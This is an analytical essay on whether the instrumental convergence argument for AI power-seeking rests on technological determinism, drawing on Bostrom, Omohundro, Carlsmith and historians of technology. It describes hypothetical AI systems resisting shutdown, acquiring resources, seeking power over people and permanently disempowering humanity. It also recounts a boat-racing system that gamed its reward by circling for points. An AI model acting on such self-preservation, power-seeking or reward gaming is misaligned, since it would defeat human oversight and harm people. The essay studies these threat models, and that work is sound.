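# Does the instrumental convergence argument presuppose technological determinism?

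## The two claims and three ways they could be connected

Instrumental convergence is the idea, from the study of artificial intelligence, that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and having resources, because those means help with nearly any goal. Technological determinism is an older idea, from the history and sociology of technology, that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society as it does so. Both ideas come up in the debate over whether advanced AI could take control away from people. Writers who fear that outcome rely on instrumental convergence, and some critics reply that such fears are a case of technological determinism. If instrumental convergence does rest on determinism, then historians' evidence against determinism also counts against the fear.

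### What agents with goals would do

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for most people. Someone saving for a boat and someone bringing up three children both file one, since trouble with the tax office would get in the way of either aim. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) uses tax returns to show that agents can converge on the same instrumental goal without a special urge to pursue it. Hardly anyone has a drive to file taxes, but people with quite different aims do it because it helps them achieve those aims.

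The argument about machines goes back to the computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*. The central example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained that the robot chooses whatever actions lead to more and better chess. Being switched off would end its games, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will act to prevent that. Similar reasoning leads it to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources, although survival and wealth are not part of its goal. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so the claim is about what happens by default.

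Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording, which has two parts. The first is that getting certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that these things are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The philosopher David Thorstad calls the first part Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Bostrom joins them with the word "implying", and much of the later dispute is about whether usefulness does imply pursuit. Bostrom's informal introduction is also stronger than the thesis itself, referring to "almost any" agent and "almost any" goal where the formal wording has "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals.

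The thesis comes with five examples of convergent means:

- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around next year can still work on its goal next year, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival as such.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals. A future self with other goals would work for those instead.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning usually makes for better decisions.
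- Technological perfection, by which Bostrom means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. Given mature technology, an agent can turn space, time, matter and energy to almost any purpose.

Together these come close to what the debate calls power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

All five have exceptions, which Bostrom discusses at some length. An agent might change its own goals so that trading partners can trust it. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or whose rivals already hold them, may not find the effort worthwhile.

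As a rough threshold, GreaterWrong's AI-safety reference page *Instrumental convergence* counts a type of strategy as convergent if it contains the best available plan for at least 90% of possible goals. A plan can help with a goal without being the best one available. If you want to be in San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a flight beats staying at home, but hardly anyone will pay that if another seller offers the flight for $400. So one has to show both that a strategy helps with most goals and that no plan without it would do better. This is plausible for something as broad as "acquire resources" and much less so for "acquire resources with pickaxes".

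Instrumental convergence worries people mostly in combination with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might therefore care only about the decimals of pi. If both claims are true, such a machine would in many situations have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, possibly including people.

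### Technological determinism and the people accused of it

The historian of technology Ronald Kline defines technological determinism as the combination of two claims, that technology develops according to an internal logic, independently of social influence, and that technology determines social change. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone might think that engineering necessity dictates each new generation of engines but that societies are free to use engines as they like. Someone else might think that governments and firms steer invention, but that the results then change everyone's lives whether they like it or not. A strict determinist accepts both claims, while softer versions leave some room for choice. Few people call themselves technological determinists. The term is mostly used as an accusation, and several authors have recently directed it at people who warn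 about AI.

The plainest version comes from *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They put technological determinism first among the philosophical weaknesses they see in the debate, writing that narratives about superintelligence "assume technology ever progresses inevitably". They also object that a guess that such AI might one day exist is then treated as a given that constrains every other policy choice, when building it should be one outcome that a society may promote or avoid. As a result, they argue, people ask how to align superintelligence with human values and stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them.

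Müller and Spielkamp's examples of determinism are uneven. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who announced that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board). That is a statement of confidence from someone trying to build it. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who calculate that the effective cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, and that business as usual would require the trends behind this growth to stop. But someone can extrapolate a trend and still believe that a law could stop it. Their example of a gloomier determinism, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the oddest choice, since its title calls for shutting AI development down, which makes sense only if people are able to do so. The point about framing still holds, because a forecast can crowd out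 the question of whether to build at all, even if nobody who makes the forecast thinks the outcome is inevitable.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the charge more widely. They read one manifesto from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI may wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. They asked, among other things, whether each text depicts AI's development as inevitable, and they conclude that all three camps present the technology's path as predetermined. Some of their own observations count against this conclusion. They report that MIRI wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI, and that DAIR treats AI as something people can reshape or refuse. One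 text is also limited evidence of what a whole camp thinks.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, instead criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over more of the work. Jedlička objects that in these scenarios every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Kline's terms, this objection is mainly to the second part of determinism, that society gives way to the technology, whereas AlgorithmWatch objects mainly to the first, that the technology will arrive whatever people decide.

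Both complaints concern forecasts, but the instrumental convergence thesis is a conditional: if an agent has goals of a suitable kind and reasons well enough, it will tend to seek certain means. Someone could fully accept the thesis and still be certain that nobody will ever build such an agent. GreaterWrong makes this point under the heading "Claims about instrumental convergence are not futurological predictions". It also accepts that developers might build agents that don't gather resources, for instance by giving them limited tasks and a penalty for large effects on the world. The thesis implies only that developers would have to do this on purpose.

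A critic could still find quotable lines in the founding texts. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would "converge on a particular architecture", called it hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves, and described self-improvement as "in some sense a force of nature". These lines do make technology sound autonomous, but the mechanism behind them is more modest. A system that can modify itself will treat barriers to useful modifications as problems to solve, because the modifications serve its goal. The talk also begins and ends with a call to design these systems very carefully, which would be pointless if design made no difference.

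Bostrom is even further from determinism. His paper gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, and the first is to find out who will build it and what goals they will want it to have. He warns against a determinist premise even in the section on technological perfection, where one would be most likely to appear. He writes that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons, and that whether a technology is better depends on its social setting and on whose values one uses to judge it.

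### Presupposition, shared form and shared weakness

None of this clears the thesis. It could be connected with determinism in three ways, and people easily run them together.

An argument presupposes determinism if the argument fails when determinism is false. Two arguments share a form if they use the same kind of inference. The suspicion here is that, in both, the premise is that something is useful and the conclusion is that it will occur. In the instrumental convergence argument, resources would help most agents, so agents will pursue them. In the argument for technological determinism, the power loom makes cheaper cloth, so it will spread. Two arguments share a weakness if the same objection damages each independently.

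A resident of a small river town might predict that the bakery by the ferry landing will lose customers next year because people will use the new bridge instead of the ferry. This prediction presupposes another, that the bridge will open. The two differ in form, since the one about the bridge rests on a signed contract and the one about the bakery rests on people's bread-buying habits. They also don't share a weakness in the sense above. The builder going bankrupt would undermine the bakery prediction only by making the bridge less likely to open, and the bridge would still open if the bakery's customers stayed loyal.

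Two predictions can have the same form without either presupposing the other. For example, one might predict that people in a town will carry umbrellas in November because umbrellas are useful in the rain, and that the town will get a second bridge because a second bridge would be useful. The obvious objection to the bridge prediction is that everyone would benefit a little, but nobody has both the money and the authority to build it. That objection doesn't apply to the umbrella prediction, because the person who would get wet also decides whether to carry an umbrella.

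Finally, the baker expects to sell out on Saturday because the bakery has sold out every Saturday since spring, and the ferry operator expects a full boat because a walking club has booked forty seats. Neither prediction depends on the other, but a storm on Saturday would make both wrong.

When Bostrom infers that an agent will pursue something because it is useful, the agent that would benefit is also the one that chooses, as with the umbrella. When a determinist infers that a society will adopt a machine because it is efficient, as with the second bridge, it is often unclear who benefits, who chooses, and whether they are the same people. Omohundro reasons in both ways. His chess robot works out that it had better stay switched on, but he also argues in the talk that markets and natural selection make agents more rational without anyone having to intend it, because competitors exploit the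 irrational ones.

Whether the instrumental convergence thesis presupposes determinism is a separate question from whether the longer argument that AI may disempower humanity does. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divide that longer argument into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. Instrumental convergence is an answer to the first. If the argument relies on determinism at all, it most likely does so in answering the fourth. There, Bales and colleagues argue that some people won't take the danger seriously, that companies and governments will compete, and that a system may appear safe until after its release. These are claims about incentives and mistakes, and one can hold them without thinking that technology follows its own course.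 The claim about competition is a possible exception, because strong enough competition might leave nobody with a real choice.

The two claims could share a weakness even if neither presupposes the other. Bales and colleagues report an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that the goals of future AI systems will come from human intentions, technical limits and training materials, so they won't be a random draw from all possible goals. If so, it matters little that power helps with a wide range of possible goals, and we need to know whether it helps with the goals these systems will actually have. Historians make a similar objection to technological determinism when they show that particular groups with their own interests chose one design over another that would also have worked.

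Goertzel's objection is a good one, but it assumes that a system will pursue the goal its developers chose. In a counterexample from Bales and colleagues, developers trained a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. The system learned to steer the boat in circles and collect points instead of winning the race. The objection is therefore strongest where developers can tell what a system has learned to pursue before they use it, and weaker where they find out only afterwards.

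## What technological determinists claim

Kline's two claims, that technology follows its own logic and that it determines social change, cover several different positions. A determinist might mean that inventions can come in only one order, that the more efficient machine always wins, or that large systems become very hard to change once built. Evidence against one of these may not count against the others. In *Introductory essay*, for example, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) think it is partly true that technology shapes society, though no technology does so alone, but they call it a mistake to think that technology changes independently of society. They worry, as Müller and Spielkamp do about AI, that people who believe this will stop asking how to shape technology.

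### A fixed order of inventions

The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave a careful defence of determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* He took up Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. He asked whether the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and whether either machine brings a particular kind of society with it.

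Heilbroner thought that the order was fixed. Technical progress, he wrote, follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". A society can't reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first living through the age of electricity. He meant this only for societies that want to develop technology for production, and he offered three pieces of evidence:

- Simultaneous invention. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a shared frontier and not picking ideas at random.
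- The absence of leaps. Most advances look small in retrospect. Nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700.
- Predictability. Heilbroner believed that many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

Heilbroner did not regard this as proof. The point about predictability is the weakest, since people can be willing to predict and still be wrong, and his own footnotes mention a catalogue of failed forecasts. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply to the point about simultaneous invention that apparent duplicates often turn out to differ in important ways. Even true duplicates would show only that inventors depend on earlier work, and several next steps could still be open at once. Another of Heilbroner's footnotes quotes S. C. Gilfillan, an early writer on the sociology of invention, who counted 21 basically different means of flying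 and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner took the list as a sign that inventions come in clusters and so aren't random, but it also shows that one problem can have many solutions.

His better argument was that the sequence results from two constraints. One is knowledge, because people can't apply what nobody knows. The other is skill in making things. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and even Watt and Boulton struggled to make the piston fit. Many other industries also had to be able to supply the parts, and they took a long time to build up the necessary capital. These constraints explain why some technologies can't come early, but they don't show that any technology has to come at all.

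Heilbroner argued that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and a certain kind of supervision. Craftsmen with hand tools could work at home and at irregular hours, while a steam-driven factory needed people on site whenever the machinery was running. But the Soviet Union called itself socialist even though its machinery resembled that of the older capitalist countries. Heilbroner therefore thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager, rather than the industrial capitalist. He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but didn't claim to know whether they would work for capitalists or for commissars. He also thought that society influences technology, since people who design machines have to consider how educated workers are and how much they cost. He called this position "soft determinism",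 a term he borrowed from William James.

Heilbroner then limited the problem to one historical period, "high capitalism and low socialism". Some societies have put little effort into invention, and those that do invent respond to incentives. For example, manufacture with interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, where it had too little support from either the government or the market, but succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. In his view, markets in the capitalist West began to determine which machines spread, while a belief in laissez-faire discouraged governments from softening the effects. To people living through this, new technology seemed to come from nowhere, regardless of what they wanted. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology.

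This makes Heilbroner's determinism conditional on institutions. If a society established effective public control, his thesis would stop applying to it, but this would not prove him wrong. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue against determinism, but their position is quite similar to his. They write that technical change is inevitable because firms in a competitive market can't stand still if they want to survive. On their account, the pressure comes from how a society organises its economy.

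### Which of these claims are determinist

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three kinds of account that people call technological determinism. In normative accounts, a society has made efficiency and productivity its goals and no longer judges technology by ethical or political standards, so technology seems to run by itself. In unintended-consequences accounts, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or controls. In nomological accounts, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave society only one course, whatever people want.

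Bimber counts only nomological accounts as technological determinism, because only they are both technological and deterministic. In a normative account, people's values determine what happens, and people could adopt other values. Unintended consequences may also be avoidable. The managers who first put email in every office probably didn't foresee how much of the day it would take up, but that doesn't mean it had to take up that much. By Bimber's test, Heilbroner's fixed sequence might qualify, but his explanation of why technology seems unaffected by people's wishes does not, since it depends on markets and on a political belief in leaving markets alone.

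In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Feenberg separates two claims about technical progress. The first, which a critic of determinism can accept, is that technology moves from less to more advanced forms. The second is that it does so through a single sequence of necessary stages. Feenberg rejects the second and thinks technology could reach higher levels along more than one track.

Few of the positions people actually hold are as strict as the nomological one. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin survey writing on new media and conclude that technological and social determinism are the ends of a continuum. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that a technology can move along such a continuum as it ages. People can still steer a young technology, but as it grows into a large system, it gains what Hughes called technological momentum and becomes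 harder to redirect.

Another essay by Feenberg, *Momentum*, explains how this happens. An airline industry needs trained pilots and mechanics, airports designed for its planes, and arrangements for sharing airspace. Each part suits the others, so changing one means changing many. An organisation's early technical choices also shape its culture, and its members stop exploring alternatives. A post on The Society Pages points out that even a replacement usually has to incorporate some of the old system. Economists use the related term path dependence when an early choice changes the surroundings so much that nobody can go back. For example, Americans chose private cars, built distant suburbs and dismantled public transport, so people in most American cities now need a car.

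A system's direction comes from a choice that could have gone otherwise, though its momentum can look like determinism to anyone who encounters it after it is well established. Unlike strict determinism, the theory also gives a practical reason to think hard about a technology before investing heavily in it.

### The Mechanize essay

Heilbroner called his evidence suggestive and his determinism soft. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend something much stronger. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival. Whatever anyone decides now, they argue, humanity will end up with much the same technologies in much the same sequence. Their argument has three steps:

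1. People discover the order in which technologies become possible. They do not choose it.
2. Where a technology gives a large and quick advantage, no attempt to do without it lasts.
3. AI that replaces workers entirely will have such an advantage over AI that only assists them, so its creation is inevitable.

Drago replies to each step in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Both sides have a commercial interest. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing the kind of AI the post recommends.

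To support the first step, Barnett and colleagues repeat Heilbroner's point about simultaneous invention, with cases such as the telephone, and add that civilisations without contact developed similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, street grids and a tax bureaucracy, as Spain did. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They also apply the idea to AI, estimating that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. GPT-4's developers trained it in 2022.

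Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this determines what people do next. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Nothing in engineering requires tools for cyberattacks to come before defences against them. Drago also points out that Google chose to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI's first donors expected no return. In Drago's view, such choices brought general AI decades closer, though that figure is a guess. A determinist could answer that somebody else would have done the same a little later. But a determinist who says this gives up on predicting the timing, and "sooner or later" is very hard to test, because someone who allows unlimited time can count every missing invention as one that hasn't arrived yet.

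Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that people did restrain, which seem to contradict the second step. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

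Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that any technology people gave up wasn't decisive. The objection seems fair for cloning but less so for nuclear power, because anyone could have listed the substitutes and their prices beforehand. A proper test would rate many technologies for the advantage they offer, without looking at what became of them, and then check which ones people managed to restrain. Barnett and colleagues instead pick a few cases where restraint failed, including the printing press and encryption.

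Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete on cost. Barnett and colleagues could reply that energy sources have substitutes, so their theory allows people a choice. But renewable energy became a good substitute only because people paid to develop it. Whether a technology is replaceable therefore depends partly on policy, and one that no country can do without today may be easier to give up in thirty years. People also had to overcome some momentum to adopt renewable energy, since the electricity industry had developed around huge central power stations.

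The second step also assumes that governments will be as bad at restraining technology as they were in the past. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, another of the essay's examples, failed because people smuggled the designs abroad. That failure is evidence of how much people wanted the machines, but also of what a government in the early nineteenth century could enforce. Heilbroner allowed for this by limiting determinism to a time when the means of controlling technology were still rudimentary. Barnett and colleagues drop that restriction without showing that those means can't improve.

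For the third step, they compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with better tools still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They apply similar reasoning to nearly every job and conclude that firms and countries that refuse to automate will fall behind. Drago replies that AI that assists people might stay competitive, because very many people would pay for tools that kept them employable, and products tend to get cheaper as more people buy them. Drago admits that none of this is guaranteed. Part of the reply relied on how unreliable AI agents were in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. The reply therefore shows at most that full automation isn't inevitable, and gives little reason to think it unlikely.

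Drago also asks why people who believe that automation is inevitable need to recruit anyone, and compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to help start one. This isn't quite a contradiction, because Barnett and colleagues want automation to come sooner and say that people can still choose the timing. But if so, the people who speed up automation are responsible for its speed and for whatever depends on it, such as whether new laws are ready in time.

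### Four objections

Four objections make up much of the criticism of determinism, and all of them can also apply to other arguments that something will happen because it is useful.

One objection is that usefulness doesn't fix a single design. Feenberg writes that there is generally "a surplus of workable solutions" to a problem. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, illustrates this with steamboats: the deep, narrow boats that worked on the Hudson gave way on the Mississippi to broad, shallow ones. That example is compatible with determinism, since each river might still have had one best boat. Missiles are a better example. MacKenzie and Wajcman report that American and Soviet designers both started from the German V-2 and ended up with significantly different missiles. The objection also applies to institutions. According to *technological inevitability*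 (2008), other arrangements would have served Chicago's grain trade about as well as the grain elevator and the futures market did. But the objection is weaker against more general predictions, such as that both the Americans and the Soviets would build ballistic missiles, which they did.

Hindsight causes a different problem by hiding the paths that people didn't take. Feenberg calls determinism a kind of Whig history, which tells the past as if it had always been heading for the present. For years people rode high-wheeled bicycles and the modern kind for different purposes, but the high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy forerunner. In *Technological Change Isn’t Linear*, the American Historical Association quotes the historian Barbara Hahn, who explains that historians of technology study failures to find out what makes a technology work. Lists of simultaneous inventions similarly can't include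 the useful things that nobody invented. Guarding against hindsight requires making the prediction before looking at the outcome, and counting the misses as well as the hits.

Determinists also often leave out the mechanism. A useful thing comes about only if somebody is both able and motivated to produce it. MacKenzie and Wajcman describe Soviet factory managers, whose rewards depended on meeting quarterly output targets. Better products would have helped the economy, but developing them was risky for managers and promised little extra reward. When the government tied rewards more closely to profit in 1965, innovation slowed further, because planners still fixed prices and the most profitable goods were old ones that had become cheap to make. A determinist can meet this objection by naming a mechanism, usually competition between firms or states.

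The last objection concerns scale. In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed ten years of writing on technology and found no consensus on determinism. Some business historians argued that technology had determined the structure of modern firms, while labour historians described workers who rejected the machines managers tried to introduce, or limited their effects. Misa thought the scale of a study explained this disagreement better than the writer's academic field. Writers who took a broad view gave machines a causal role in history, while those who studied events closely did not.

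This could mean that the broad view hides people's choices, or that the choices vary but largely cancel out, so that a real pattern is visible only from a distance. The passengers on the 8.15 train all have different reasons for travelling, but the train is still full every weekday. It is risky to use evidence from one scale to support a prediction at another. We can't use a pattern that holds over centuries to predict what a particular laboratory will build next year, or use a close study of that laboratory to rule out that its rivals would have built the same thing.

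## The power-seeking argument, premise by premise

The instrumental convergence thesis alone does not imply that AI will take control away from people. That conclusion also requires claims about who will build AI agents, who will release them and whether anyone will stop them, and one of these claims could easily contain an unstated determinist assumption. Carlsmith's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), states these claims separately and gives each a probability.

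Carlsmith's report is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as engineering, hacking or military strategy. They use a model of the world to make plans and carry them out, and that model is good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. Such a system is misaligned if it does things its designers didn't intend because of a problem with its objectives. An employee who steals from the company is misaligned in this sense, while one who gives a bad presentation is just incompetent.

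The argument covers the period up to 2070 and has six premises. The table uses the names Thorstad (2026) gave them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The probabilities are Carlsmith's, and each is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Content | Kind of claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | What people will be able to build | 65% |
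| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | What people will have reason to build | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. | What people can build with the methods they have, and how the resulting agents choose | 40% |
| Power-Seeking | Some misaligned systems, once in use, seek power over people and do over a trillion dollars' worth of damage. | How agents choose, and what people release | 65% |
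| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | What agents can achieve, and how people respond | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power destroys much of the value of humanity's future. | A value judgement | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Instrumental convergence starts from a claim about which means serve which ends. That claim isn't one of the six premises, but it serves as a reason to believe Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking.

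### Inevitable, likely and by default

By default, the grass on a football pitch grows knee-high over the summer, but it is unlikely to be knee-high in August because clubs employ people to mow it. If the groundskeeper quits, long grass becomes likely but not inevitable, since the players could mow the pitch. So a claim about what happens by default leaves open how much effort people will make to prevent it. A claim about what is likely includes a guess about that effort, and a claim that something is inevitable implies that no effort would prevent it.

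Most statements of the power-seeking argument use the weaker words. Carlsmith expects APS systems with problematic objectives to seek power "in general and by default", but he calls this an empirical claim with possible exceptions. For example, a system controlling an electricity grid might scheme to supply only one of two towns without ever considering a plan that would give it more power. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens its version with the claim that "Humans will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals". Bales and colleagues advise their readers to treat such arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof or very high probability.

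But whether a forecast is determinist depends on whether the forecaster would give a different number if people were going to choose differently, not on how cautiously the forecast is worded. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance doesn't think that anyone can change it. Someone can also be 99% sure that the post office will open on Monday and know that the staff could go on strike. Carlsmith's forecast depends on what people will choose as well as on what machines will do. He gives Power-Seeking a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects people to see smaller failures first and respond to them, and partly because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

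This suggests a test for each premise. Suppose that social choices heavily shape technology, so that governments, companies and the public could take AI in very different directions. A premise presupposes determinism if this supposition alone makes it false. If the premise is true after some choices and false after others, it is a prediction about which choices people will make, and one can doubt it without accusing anyone of determinism.

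One society might build only narrow tools that each do a limited job on request. Another might build open-ended agents, give them instructions such as "run this company", and leave them to work out how.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Goal Realization is the claim that certain things are useful for many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Neither claim specifies how far the agents would go. Thorstad argues that the power-seeking argument needs a third claim to reach its conclusion. This claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

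Goal Realization is about one goal at a time, but an agent usually has several, and something that serves one may do great damage to another. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, and he is happy to draw a monthly salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people pursue money by robbing banks, and most would find ruling the world unappealing even if they could manage it.

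Carlsmith notes that most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low for them, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People may therefore look unambitious only because power is usually hard to get, and a much more capable agent would find it easier.

The two examples are compatible. Picking up the cheque takes almost no effort and, as Carlsmith tells it, hurts nobody. The bank robbery hurts people, which deters Thorstad even when he imagines that it would be easy. If greater ability makes power easy for an AI system to get, something other than difficulty has to restrain it, such as concern for the people who would lose out or safeguards that work even against a very capable system.

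Even some philosophers who take the risk seriously accept much of Thorstad's point. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, agree that an AI system could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. For their purposes, they write, instrumental convergence only has to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. They add that the danger would be greater if people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems, took the products of their labour and frustrated most of their goals, because the systems would then have more to gain from resisting. How far an agent goes to gain power would then depend partly on how people treat it, which a society can choose.

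Goal Realization passes the test easily. It is true in a society that builds only tools, and would be true in one with no computers at all, just as boats are useful for crossing rivers even where nobody wants to cross one. Social arrangements affect which means are useful. Money, for example, is of little use to a system that can't hold an account or pay anyone. But some means would still be useful.

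Goal Pursuit is more ambiguous, because "intelligent agents" could mean the agents that are possible or the agents that people will actually build. If it is a claim about possible agents, it doesn't depend on what any society builds. If it is a prediction about actual agents, it doesn't apply to the society that builds only tools, and its truth in the other society depends on what goals the agents have. To assess Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, one also has to know what else the agents care about and how much. Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on these details by proving theorems about what most goals would favour, but the informal argument has to rely on claims about training.

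### Whether anyone will be able to build such systems

The possibility premise is about what people will be able to do, so it could be true even if they never did it. Carlsmith bases his 65% estimate on forecasts of AI progress. Elsewhere in the report, he writes that people will probably be able to create agents that rival or exceed humans "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". He includes deliberate choice among the things that could prevent this, so his claim is hardly determinist.

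Bostrom has defended a stronger claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If people neglect one line of research, general progress may eventually make it easy enough to need little effort, or they may reach the same capability by another route.

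The condition in the conjecture leaves less room for choice than it may seem to, because people can avoid meeting it only by stopping technological development in general. If a society banned research on AI agents and carried on with everything else, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture would still imply that somebody eventually acquires the ability to build them. Anyone who thinks that a society can permanently forgo one important capability while developing others has to reject the conjecture. The conjecture therefore fails the test, at least if social choice is strong enough to keep such a ban in place indefinitely.

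It is weaker than Heilbroner's determinism in another respect, because it doesn't require inventions to come in a fixed order. Bostrom relies on this when he argues that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, because it can matter enormously which arrive first even if all of them arrive in the end.

The power-seeking argument doesn't need the conjecture. Possibility is a forecast about one capability by 2070. The conjecture offers little support for that forecast because it has no deadline, and someone can make the forecast from trends in computing and research while thinking the conjecture false. The conjecture also doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they have it, or even that they will get the benefits of AI from agents. If the important capability is automated scientific research, a large collection of narrow tools might provide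 it.

### A society that builds only tools

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed roughly this in 2019 and called it comprehensive AI services. He imagines many systems with bounded tasks, rather than the one general agent that others imagine. One system might translate a document, another might design a component, another might test the design, and some would help develop further services. Bales and colleagues cite him as holding that advanced AI systems without goals in the relevant sense are both possible and desirable.

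In such a society, Possibility could be true, because people who can build all these services may well know how to build an agent. Goal Realization would also be true. But with no APS systems in use, Power-Seeking would be false, and the argument would fail at that premise. The argument therefore depends on whether a society would stay like this, which is the subject of Incentives.

Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make tables is from flammable wood, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. He gives three reasons to expect incentives to build APS systems:

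- Planning and strategic awareness are useful. Running a business or a series of experiments seems to require working out what would happen after various actions and choosing among them.
- With the available methods, it may be cheaper to train a general agent and adapt it to many jobs than to automate the jobs one by one.
- These abilities might emerge in a sophisticated system even if its developers weren't aiming for them.

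He puts most weight on usefulness, and writes that it would be a substantial comfort to learn that APS systems have no special advantage. He also thinks they might have none. Many jobs don't seem to need planning, specialised systems are often better at their tasks, and the dangers could put developers off. He thinks people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine would need for a given task.

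Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives an economic reason to doubt that the market favours extremely goal-directed systems. If such systems tend to do great harm when their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause their owners smaller problems, and customers will prefer less goal-directed ones. She imagines a system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and makes business plans, but it doesn't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because it isn't looking for every possible way to increase profit. Grace still expects the market to produce more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

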